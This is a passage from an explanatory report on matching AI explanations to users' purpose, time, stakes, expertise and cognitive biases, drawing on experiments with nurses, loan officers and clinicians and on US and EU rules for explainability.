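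The maze is an unusually favorable test because the explanation contains everything needed to check the answer. An explanation such as "Lactate 3.0, breathing rate 26" lets a nurse check the readings but not whether the patient will deteriorate. The factory workers who compared heatmaps with a picture of a faultless circuit board were in a situation more like that of the maze-solvers, and they too became better at rejecting wrong advice.

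A rough formula shows why high stakes alone may not be enough. Checking is worthwhile if

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × value of correcting it > effort of checking

Suppose correcting an error is worth 20 points, checking finds half of all errors, and the effort of checking subtracts 0.5 points. A nurse who thinks the AI is wrong 10% of the time has a good reason to check, because the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 point. If she thinks it is wrong only 2% of the time, the expected benefit is 0.2 points, and doubling the stakes would raise it to only 0.4, which is still less than the effort. In that case, telling her how often the AI fails, or making the check quicker, may do more to get her to check than reminding her how serious the decision is.

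The value in the formula is also the value to the person checking, which may differ from the value to the person affected. Someone who solves a maze correctly gets the bonus themselves, but on a hospital ward or in a bank, most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on someone other than the person checking.

### When people would rather not know

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, found that an incentive can make people want predictions more and explanations less. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* summarizes his December 2025 working paper. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers would receive a real, interest-free $10,000 loan. An AI had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when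 offered one.

Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid, which gave them the same financial interest as the lender. They were more likely to look at the prediction than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment, but also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it could involve race and gender. In a condition that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often. The difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, which suggests that they were avoiding evidence of discrimination and not just extra reading.

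Vasconcelos and colleagues' account fits this result if people weigh the discomfort of learning about discrimination against the benefit of reading the explanation. But the result means that larger rewards do not reliably lead to more checking. It is also a reason not to put every explanation behind a button, since a loan officer can then avoid the ones that matter most to the applicant. A bank could show the main reasons by default and have someone whose pay doesn't depend on repayment check for unfairness.

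In Chan's second experiment, which removed the question of fairness, people also misjudged when an explanation is useful. An AI labeled a loan "high risk", possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent the time earning a full-time professional certificate.

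This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had reason to discount the label if the gap had caused it, but not if something else had. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning, in which case it went up by 23.7%.

The nurse who knows that a seizure has raised her patient's lactate is in the same position. Her knowledge is useful only if she also learns how much of the 35% risk comes from lactate, but she may feel she already knows enough. A prompt could connect the two: "Do you know of another cause for any of these readings? Check how much each one adds to the risk." Chan's guided condition is only indirect evidence for such a prompt, because the study measured what people would pay for an explanation, not whether they judged the loan better.

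### Preferred explanations in driving, loan and medical scenarios

People also prefer different explanations in different settings. Ahn and Alikhani (2025) surveyed 698 people in the US in 2022 for *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. Each person read one of six scenarios in which an AI system made a decision or prediction about them, then ranked six styles of explanation. The scenarios covered a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, good and bad medical news, and good and bad movie recommendations.

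Across all scenarios, people gave the highest ratings to a complete explanation that listed every cause. Three scenarios differed from this pattern:

| Scenario | Styles that did best |
|---|---|
| Late arrival | Complete explanation, and a comparison with the person's usual trip |
| Bad medical news | Complete explanation, and a comparison with someone not at risk |
| Refused loan | How-to explanation, and a comparison with someone who got the loan |

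The result for loans fits the purpose of how-to explanations, since a refused applicant wants to know what to change. It doesn't show that higher stakes make how-to explanations better, because the scenarios also differed in subject, urgency and whether the person could do anything about the outcome. The paper groups the driving scenario with the high-stakes ones, although the harm in it was arriving 20 minutes late.

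Participants also took the role of the person affected, so their rankings are weak evidence of what a loan officer or doctor needs. The survey did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Some comments suggest that people favored explanations that agreed with what they already believed. In the loan scenario, several participants based their ranking on whether an explanation mentioned income or employment, which they were sure mattered. An explanation that correctly revealed an unexpected reason might have ranked lower.

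Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank could reasonably use Ahn and Alikhani's results to choose a first draft of a letter to refused applicants, but it should choose a screen for its loan officers by measuring how well they decide with it.

### US rules on clinical software

The US criterion on independent review, mentioned earlier, is a condition for staying outside medical-device regulation and not a general duty to explain. To help software meet it, the Food and Drug Administration recommends providing four kinds of information, which a summary in the National Law Review lists:

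- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the medical information it needs as input
- a plain-language account of how its developers built and validated the algorithm
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including what is unknown

The first three belong in a how explanation, which the company can put in the labeling. The fourth needs a why explanation on the screen, with a note of anything missing, such as "No lactate result since yesterday."

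The ward model would probably fail the criterion however good its explanations were. The CITI Program reports that, in the agency's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally doesn't qualify, because clinicians lack the time to review the basis for its advice. The 2022 guidance covered such software under a different criterion. Covington notes that the 2026 version moved the restriction but kept the overall approach, and still didn't define "time-critical". The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to another article in the National Law Review.

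Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an example from the guidance in which software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. The ward model also predicts an emergency within 24 hours, so its maker should expect regulation and choose explanations for their value to nurses rather than in the hope of an exemption.

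### EU duties and when they apply

The EU's AI Act creates duties to explain for systems it classifies as high-risk. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to give deployers (the organizations that use a system) instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that could affect its performance. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output and include information that helps deployers interpret that output.

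The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to enable the people who supervise the system to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the law requires more when more is at stake. It doesn't require a particular type of explanation, and enabling people to interpret an output doesn't ensure that they will try.

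Neither duty applies yet, as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed both because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives credit scoring as an example of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second.

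The Act will generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market before those dates only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers the uses listed in Annex III, with one exception, so it would apply to a loan refused with the help of a credit score. It would probably not apply to the ward model, which would come under the Act as a medical device.

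The starting date of this right is not entirely clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2, 2026, the Act's general application date, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the July amendment left that date unchanged. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a refused applicant may have the right but find it hard to enforce. The exemption for older systems, as worded, also seems to cover this right.

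Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. AlgoSoc reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as covering both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result. That would require both how and why explanations, although the adviser's opinion was advice to the court and not a judgment.

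BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an Article 86 explanation should let consumers recognize a violation of their rights, including by telling them which specific data the system used. This is a consumer organization's proposal for how to read the law. The table is also an interpretation, since none of these rules mentions the four types of explanation.

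| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Types most likely to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| US independent review | Clinician | Why, with a how explanation in the labeling |
| EU Article 13 | Organization using the system | How, with accuracy figures |
| EU Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | How, why and confidence |
| EU Article 86 | Person affected | Why or why-not, plus an account of how staff used the output |

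A feature attribution alone would probably not satisfy Article 86. If a loan officer rejected an applicant because of both her credit score and a missing payslip, an attribution would explain only the score. The bank would also have to say that the payslip mattered and how much weight the officer gave to the AI. It could add a how-to explanation to help her with her next application, but the article doesn't clearly require one.

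## Adjusting for the biases a situation triggers

Bias activation means that something in the situation or on the screen triggers a particular error of judgment. One example is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. If the ward's software shows a nurse the 35% risk before she has looked at the patient, her own estimate will probably stay close to 35%, even if the patient looks much sicker than that.

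A recent dramatic case can trigger availability bias, in which people overestimate how common something is because they remember it easily. Suppose 2% of patients with sudden breathlessness have a blood clot in the lung, and a test is positive for 80% of those with a clot and 20% of those without. Among 1,000 such patients, 16 with a clot and 196 without would test positive, so a positive result means a 7.5% chance of a clot. A doctor who lost a patient to a clot last week may put the starting figure nearer 20%, and the same test result would then raise her estimate to 50%.

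A run of correct advice can trigger automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking. If each of 20 patients without an alarm has a 5% risk of deteriorating, there is a 36% chance that all 20 stay well. After such a run, a nurse may stop looking closely at patients who haven't set off the alarm, although the next one still has a 5% risk of deteriorating.

Representativeness bias means judging a case by how closely it resembles a typical one, without asking whether it resembles something else more. Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

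### Finding the bias a workflow invites

*XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, a short guide for developers, recommends identifying users' goals and likely biases before choosing an explanation, for instance by observing people at work. A team can do this in three steps:

1. List in order what the user sees, hears and decides, starting before she opens the software.
2. Compare the list with the triggers in the table.
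3. Search past cases for the mistakes that each suspected bias would cause.

| Trigger | Bias | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The user sees an answer before forming a view | Anchoring | Estimates stay close to the AI's even when it is far off |
| A rare, dramatic case happened recently | Availability | Staff test for that condition more often but rarely find it |
| The case looks like a textbook example | Representativeness | Staff miss other conditions with similar signs |
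| The user has a diagnosis in mind and chooses what to read | Confirmation | Notes mention only findings that support the diagnosis |
| The advice is usually right, and errors come to light late | Automation | Staff miss sick patients when no alarm sounds |

The third step is needed because most workflows contain several of these triggers, and a screen can't counter all of them at once.

### Matching explanations to biases

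*Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proposed explanations to counter four of the five biases. Wang and colleagues started from a published list of common errors in intensive care and the habits that help doctors avoid them. Doctors usually learn these habits in training, but Wang and colleagues looked for explanations that could prompt doctors to use them while making a decision.

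| Bias | Habit that counters it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Compare the patient with typical cases | A prototype (typical patient) for each diagnosis, with similarities and differences |
| Availability | Look up how common the condition is | The base rate of each diagnosis |
| Anchoring | Consider other diagnoses, and imagine that the first one was wrong | Reasons for several outcomes, plus how-to and what-if explanations |
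| Confirmation | Try to disprove the diagnosis | Findings before hypotheses, plus the base rate |

Prototypes counter representativeness bias by letting the doctor compare a patient with typical cases of more than one disease. A breathless patient may seem an obvious case of pneumonia until the doctor sees that his readings are closer to those of a typical patient with heart failure.

To counter availability bias, a system can show the base rate, which is the probability of an outcome before anyone considers this patient's readings. A confidence explanation can't replace the base rate because it gives the probability after the readings are considered. Wang and colleagues suggest using the starting value of a SHAP explanation as the base rate, but this works only if that value represents the average risk across patients. The ward model's starting value is the reference patient's risk of 1.8%,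 whereas the ward's average patient has a risk of about 14%.

The first of the two remedies in the anchoring row is to show the reasons for several diagnoses side by side, which gives the doctor alternatives to her first idea. The second is to imitate a premortem, in which people assume their decision turned out to be wrong and work out why. How-to and what-if explanations can prompt this exercise, but they test only the model, so a doctor anchored on her own diagnosis also needs evidence from the patient.

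To counter confirmation bias, the software shows the patient's readings before any diagnosis or risk. The user can then reason forward from the evidence, as experts tend to do. This order conflicts with the common practice of showing the output and its confidence first and putting the details behind a button. That practice limits information overload, but it gives the user a hypothesis before she sees the evidence.

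Neither order suits every task. A nurse who has to choose which of two patients to see first needs the risks immediately. With an alarm, the software can't show findings first, because the nurse already knows from the sound that the risk is high. Findings-first displays are more practical on a morning round, when the doctor has time to form her own view.

Wang and colleagues include feature attributions among the findings, but "lactate adds 1.6 to the log-odds" already shows the doctor the direction of the model's prediction. The first screen should contain only the readings so that her judgment stays independent.

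The table has no row for automation bias. For misplaced trust in general, Wang and colleagues suggest showing the model's inputs and its certainty. This again conflicts with withholding the output to prevent confirmation bias.

### Sessions with 14 clinicians

Wang and colleagues tried these ideas with 14 clinicians from one hospital, who averaged about three years' experience. The researchers built a tool that diagnosed intensive-care patients from their first 24 hours of vital signs. In sessions of about 30 minutes, each clinician thought aloud while diagnosing one or two real past cases, using whichever explanations they wanted, though the researchers sometimes prompted them to consider a particular one.

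Most of the clinicians deliberately avoided the AI's prediction at first and started with the vital signs. They wanted to see the prediction once they had a diagnosis in mind. One clinician saw that the AI was right about his first patient, started with its prediction for the second, and reached a wrong diagnosis. This fits the idea that even brief success by the AI can trigger automation bias, but it is a single case.

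The clinicians also used some explanations differently than the table suggests. They distrusted an overall similarity score for past patients and preferred to compare individual readings. Some found the long counterfactual rules tedious. The clinicians wanted to know how common a diagnosis was among similar patients, not just among all patients. That figure is more relevant, but the more readings the patients have in common, the closer it comes to a prediction. On the ward, the rate among patients with exactly the same readings would be the 35% the model already gives.

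The sessions did not measure whether any bias decreased. They had no comparison group, and the clinicians' caution may have come from distrust of a new tool. The sessions therefore show how clinicians might use such explanations but do not establish that the explanations prevent errors.

### Experiments on anchoring and confirmation

*First Impressions* (2026) reports experiments in which AI summaries appeared before or after user reviews. The summaries influenced people's attitudes and purchase intentions more when they came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. This supports showing evidence before an AI's conclusion, although findings about shopping may not apply to diagnosis.

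Anchoring is hard to measure because moving toward good advice is sensible. In the tumor-cell experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had almost as much weight in pathologists' final answers as their own first estimate. Averaging is the best way to combine two independent, equally accurate estimates, so equal weight is not in itself a bias. Other research they cite found that people usually move only about 30% of the way toward advice, which is often too little.

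The evidence for the explanations in the anchoring row is indirect. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) cite a clinical experiment in which counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21% compared with feature importance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several experiments in which people over-relied on the AI less when given reasons for an alternative answer than when given reasons for the AI's answer. Both results fit the table, but neither separates anchoring from other causes of over-reliance.

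Ha and Kim tested ways to reduce confirmation bias by combining four debiasing strategies with three types of explanation. Giving people information in advance reduced the bias, which partly supports showing base rates, though the information need not be a base rate. The study compared explanation types by their use of text and visuals, and did not compare why, what-if or confidence explanations. Text produced more trust than visuals.

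"Why" explanations may reinforce confirmation bias. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) found in *Expl(AI)ned* that people who saw feature attributions adjusted the weight they gave each piece of information to match the AI's. However, they revised their beliefs unevenly, in a pattern the researchers interpret as confirmation bias.

Support for using prototypes to counter representativeness bias and base rates to counter availability bias still comes mainly from theory and the clinicians' comments. A team using the table should treat those rows as ideas to test.

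### Trust, responsibility and automation bias

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how explanations could both reduce and increase automation bias. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with help from an AI. About half also saw a SHAP feature attribution. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so its advice was right only half the time.

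They counted harmful changes of mind, as in the tumor-cell experiment, and helpful ones, in which right advice led someone to correct a wrong first answer.

 

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency had opposing links with harmful changes. The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations.

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful changes | Calculation | Effect |
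|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible for the outcome | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

On this account, seeing how the AI works helps people catch its errors, but it also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible for the result, and these effects outweighed the benefit.

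The experiment does not establish that explanations made decisions worse. Participants made about one harmful change each on average. The paper's correlations imply that participants given explanations made about 0.3 more, but this difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.14). Perceived transparency was associated with more helpful changes as well as more harmful ones, by almost exactly the same total amount (0.174).

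The paths are also uncertain. The researchers assigned explanations at random but measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task. People who had followed the AI may have said they trusted it in order to justify their choice. The protective direct path appears only after the analysis accounts for trust and responsibility, and it barely reached significance (p = 0.045).

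### Picking up an adviser's bias

An AI's bias can also affect decisions people later make on their own. Kuhl and Bush asked participants to act as hiring managers and choose between two candidates at a time. Participants judged 20 pairs alone, 20 with an AI's recommendation and 20 more alone. Whenever a man competed with a woman, the AI always favored the man for some participants and the woman for others. Half of the groups also saw a counterfactual, for example that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if that person's education score had been higher.

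Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when the candidates had comparable qualifications. Only 8 of the 294 people in the main analysis noticed any systematic bias.

In the final phase, people who had seen recommendations alone shifted toward the gender that the AI had favored. Those who had also seen counterfactuals shifted the other way (p = 0.003 for the difference in pattern). This analysis covered only 130 participants because it was limited to pairs with equal total scores. The significant result is the difference between the two patterns, so it is less certain that either group moved from its starting point.

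Kuhl and Bush suggest that the counterfactuals led people to resist the AI's preferences, perhaps unconsciously. The reversal was also a bias, since people then favored the other gender. Counterfactuals did not significantly change how often people followed the AI while it was advising them, so a test that ended there would have missed the effect.

A warning may be a simpler safeguard. In the medical experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found that emphasizing the AI's risk of error reduced how much its bias influenced people's decisions. A hospital could describe an AI as "wrong in 20 of 100 cases" instead of "80% accurate".

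### Whether convincing explanations create bias

An explanation may persuade people just by being there, as experiments cited in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw visual explanations tended to believe that a model's predictions were correct even when they weren't. However, that experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the belief.

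People may also judge an explanation by whether it matches their expectations, which *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) calls explanation confirmation bias. The researchers noticed this bias in themselves while choosing methods for their experiment. They rated an explanation highly when it highlighted the words they would have highlighted.

Other results count against the idea that explanations mainly persuade. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected mistakes in a text. Participants over-relied on the AI least with full explanations, more with partial ones, and most with none. If explanations worked only by sounding convincing, full ones should have caused the most over-reliance.

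The difference probably depends on whether people can check the AI's answer, as with the mazes and circuit boards described earlier. People can trace a path or reread a sentence, but they can't tell from an attribution for a car's price whether the price is right.

### Changing the procedure instead

A hospital can also counter bias by changing when advice appears or what the user must do first. Researchers call these procedures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgments and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause before a final diagnosis.

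*To Trust or to Think* tested three designs with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. In the first design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In the second, they had to click to see them, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds. The AI was right 75% of the time.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing procedures |
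|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing procedures helped people resist wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing procedures, compared with 72% when they saw the advice at once. Participants also rated the forcing procedures as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The three procedures did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting or clicking.

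Forcing procedures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three such procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

With a strong model, answering before seeing the AI's opinion may have little benefit. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked on difficult cases with a language model. The model alone scored about as well as the doctors did with its help. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first (p = 0.026).

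Doctors who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference became significant, at 723 seconds compared with 631. Of the doctors who answered first, 98% enjoyed using the tool, compared with 96% of the others.

In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The transcripts suggested that these answers influenced the AI's analysis, even though it had been instructed to assess the case independently. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software send the model only the case at first, and add the doctor's answer later, if at all.

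Even an independent AI can reinforce a mistake the user has already made. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) found that pathologists aligned more with the AI when its advice resembled their own wrong first estimate. Some of that agreement would have occurred anyway, since a person who estimates 20% once will often do so again. But the paper also cites a study of ear infections in which almost no physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it. Those cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

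Asking people for a reason before the AI's advice appears could make their first answer more careful, but the evidence is indirect. *Bias in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning*, which studied diagnosis without AI, found that confirmation bias persisted across three opportunities to seek information (90%, 84% and 77%). It suggests that psychologists should record the evidence for and against each part of a decision. Asking only for supporting reasons might commit people more firmly to a wrong answer.

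On the morning round, the ward's software could therefore ask, "How likely is this patient to deteriorate, and what finding would change your mind?" If the question takes 20 seconds, asking it for 30 patients adds ten minutes to the round. The hospital could save time by asking only about patients whose risk is near the alarm threshold, but staff would soon learn that the question signals a borderline patient. Asking about a few randomly chosen patients as well would weaken that signal.

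## Putting the factors together into a choice

A team can choose an explanation by settling eight points in this order:

1. Purpose: what will the user do after reading it?
2. Time: how long can she spend on it, and what does each second cost?
3. Stakes: what does each kind of error cost, who pays, and can anyone undo it?
4. Expertise: what can she check for herself?
5. Bias: which error of judgment is the situation likely to trigger?
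6. Type: which explanation serves the purpose within these limits?
7. Order: what does she see first?
8. On demand: what goes behind a button, into training or into a later review?

Purpose comes first because it rules out the most types of explanation. A nurse who has to accept or reject an alarm has little use for a how-to explanation, however much time she has. Time comes next because none of the later factors can extend it. Even when a patient may die, the nurse has no more time to read. The stakes then determine how much checking the decision needs, and the user's expertise determines whether she can do it. Bias comes after these because it mainly affects the order in which the screen presents information and the procedure for using it.

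The best order for the information on the screen also depends on how long people have to read it. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) describes earlier research that kept the wording of an explanation the same but put the information each user considered most important first. The effect of this reordering varied with the time available for reading.

This sequence is a matter of judgment, because no experiment has compared it with another. A team may also have to go back a step if it finds that the user cannot check the advice, since accepting or rejecting that advice may then be the wrong task to give her.

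### Whether an explanation is worth the time

A simple rule is to show an explanation when

gain in accuracy × cost of an error > added seconds × cost per second

Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, an error costs $1,000, and reading the explanation takes 20 seconds. The explanation saves an average of 0.04 × $1,000 = $40 per decision. It is worth showing if each second of delay costs $1, because reading then costs $20, but not if each second costs $3, because reading then costs $60. Units other than dollars also work, as long as errors and delay are measured in the same one.

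Users make a similar trade-off. The simulation by Bin Rawshan and colleagues assumes that people choose a way of reasoning by weighing their chance of being right against speed. A nurse who values their time more than the hospital assumed may therefore skip an explanation that passes the test.

The gain in accuracy is the hardest number to obtain, and four points is optimistic. Haag's average was closer to 1.35 points, under the earlier assumption about how widely scores vary. A gain of that size is worth 13.5, so 20 seconds of reading would be worthwhile only if each second were worth less than about 0.7.

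Assigning the same cost to every error can also mislead. Suppose that, for every 100 patients, an explanation prevents five unnecessary calls to the doctor but causes one extra miss. Accuracy still rises by four points. With the ward's costs of 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a miss, the explanation avoids 15 in costs and adds 7. With costs of 1 and 20, it avoids 5 and adds 20, so it does harm even if reading it takes no time. A team should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

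An explanation can take attention away from the evidence, a drawback that timing people won't reveal. In the eye-tracking part of *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, people who saw explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the roster they were judging. The explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions people accepted or how confident they were. The paper suggests that reading the explanation replaced some of their own checking.

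The rule can support showing an explanation for some patients on a ward but not others. Suppose the four-point gain is an average of 12 points for the fifth of patients near the alarm threshold and 2 points for everyone else. At 3 per second, the 20 seconds of reading count as 60 against the explanation for each patient. Its benefit is 120 for a patient near the threshold and 20 for any other patient, so the ward should show it only for patients near the threshold.

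### Four cases

A nurse responding to an alarm has one minute to decide whether to call the doctor about the patient with the 35% risk. She needs a why explanation with confidence, short enough to fit on a single line: "35% risk of deterioration within 24 hours: lactate 3.0, breathing rate 26." An experienced nurse doesn't need an explanation of lactate. She already knows the risk from the alarm, so the screen need not hide it. The full attribution goes behind a button, the how explanation is covered in her training, and the what-if explanation is left for the morning round.

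A false alarm takes about 20 minutes of a doctor's time, or 1,200 seconds. If the nurse's time is worth the same, a line that takes five seconds to read has to prevent one unnecessary call in 240 alarms to save as much time as it uses. A chart that takes a minute to read would have to prevent one in 20. This comparison counts only staff time, and any harm to the patient from the delay would make the chart a worse choice.

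A senior physician has a week to decide whether a patient should have an irreversible operation. If a wrong decision is as bad as losing 100,000 seconds of her time, ten minutes of reading is worthwhile if it raises her accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The explanation therefore doesn't need to be shortened to save time, and the main concern is that the model's recommendation will anchor her.

The software can show the clinician the test results first and ask for a provisional plan. It then shows the recommendation, the main reasons for it, the case for the best alternative, and the uncertainty if it is large enough to change the decision. What-if controls let her check whether a plausible measurement error would change the recommendation, with a label saying that they don't predict the effect of treatment. The evidence for asking first is mixed, and doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues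 did no better that way. But it does record what she thought before she saw the advice, and the extra time matters little when the decision isn't urgent.

If a loan officer has 200 routine files, reading reasons for 20 seconds per file would take her 67 minutes. The risk score is enough for clear approvals. For refusals and files near the cutoff, the bank should show the main reasons, which would take her 20 minutes to read if there are 60 such files. The bank should not put these reasons behind a button, because participants in Chan's loan experiment tended to avoid explanations when they gained from repayment. The how-to explanation belongs in the letter to the applicant.

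A long run of correct scores can also lead the officer to stop checking. The bank could hide the score on a few randomly chosen files until she has made her own judgment. This would also show whether she still catches bad approvals.

A new nurse learning the system can practice on past patients, where her mistakes won't harm anyone. She can start with the how explanation, predict whether the alarm would sound for each patient, and then check her prediction. When she is wrong, she can use what-if controls to find where the output changes. The value rule doesn't apply directly, because the benefit comes in later decisions.

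*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on whether software can choose the help that teaches people most. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for fictional characters. For each question, software chose whether to provide no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. It had learned from 142 earlier participants which kind of help worked best in which circumstances. One version was designed to improve accuracy on the current question, and another to improve accuracy on later questions answered without help.

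In an experiment with 316 people, those who scored low on need for cognition learned more from the learning version than from the accuracy version, but not significantly more than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In a second experiment, with 964 people, the learning version had no significant advantage over the accuracy version. The researchers measured what people learned about exercise, not what they learned about the AI. Practice with explanations but no recommendations is therefore worth trying with trainees, though its benefit is unproven.

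### When the factors conflict

High stakes call for careful checking, which is impossible when there is little time. A longer explanation is a poor compromise, since the nurse may only half read it. The time available should determine what the screen shows, and the stakes should be managed elsewhere in the process. The hospital can set the threshold, train staff and agree on plans before the emergency, and review the decision afterwards. During the emergency, a nurse who can't check the advice should prefer a step that someone can reverse, such as calling the doctor.

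When there is no reversible step, the hospital needs to know whether staff under the same time limit do better with or without the advice. People in a hurry also make more mistakes on their own, as the pathologists in the tumor-cell experiment did, so withholding advice is not necessarily the cautious choice.

A novice facing a serious decision needs help most but is least able to judge whether that help is good. Suppose a junior doctor is right in 60% of such cases alone and 75% with the AI's recommendation, while a senior colleague is right in 90%. If an error causes a loss of 1,000, the expected losses per case are 400, 250 and 100. Referring the case to the senior colleague is worthwhile if the referral adds a loss of less than 150, including any harm from waiting. If no senior colleague is available, the junior doctor should see the AI's recommendation.

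The answer changes for patients the model handles badly. If the junior doctor would be right only 50% of the time with the recommendation, the expected loss rises to 500, and she would do better without it. The screen should then show the readings and the reason there is no recommendation. Removing the recommendation but keeping the explanation may not help. Buçinca and colleagues found more over-reliance with explanations alone than with any other kind of help, perhaps because a remark such as "pilates supports flexibility goals" reveals the suggested answer.

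Their accuracy version mostly withheld help when the AI was wrong and gave a recommendation when it was right. In both experiments, people made more correct decisions with this version than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first, those who scored high on need for cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. But this version relied on knowing whether the AI was right, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. A hospital's software would have only an estimate of the model's confidence, so the gain would probably be smaller.

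A purpose may also call for two types of explanation when there is room for no more than two. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps without repeating much. A feature attribution goes well with a counterfactual because the attribution gives the reasons for the output and the counterfactual gives a change that would alter it. But decision rules and counterfactuals largely repeat each other. A counterfactual and global feature importance have so little in common that readers may struggle to connect them.

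This framework has not been tested with users, and the interviews for *Explanation Navigator* are a reason for caution. Seven of the nine participants wrongly assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original output. When Xuan and colleagues showed several explanations together, some participants took apparent agreement between the explanations as confirmation of a mistaken belief. A screen with two explanations should therefore show which question each one answers.

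### Recommendations for common situations

In the table, "measured" means an experiment tested the display, or one very like it, on a similar task. "Inferred" means the recommendation follows from results on other tasks or from what the explanation contains. "Judgment" means there is little direct evidence either way.

| Situation | Show first | On request or elsewhere | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
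| Alarm, experienced nurse, one minute | Risk and one or two reasons | Full reasons on request, how in training | Inferred |
| Irreversible treatment, senior physician, no hurry | Test results, then advice with reasons and uncertainty | What-if and results by patient group | Judgment |
| Routine yes-or-no decisions where only accuracy matters | Advice alone | Why | Measured: explanations add little on average |
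| Loan refusal or borderline file | Main reasons | How-to in the applicant's letter | Inferred |
| Trainee learning the system | How, with practice cases and feedback | What-if | Inferred |
| Inspector with a picture of a faultless part | Heatmap beside the picture | How in training | Measured for the heatmap, inferred for the rest |
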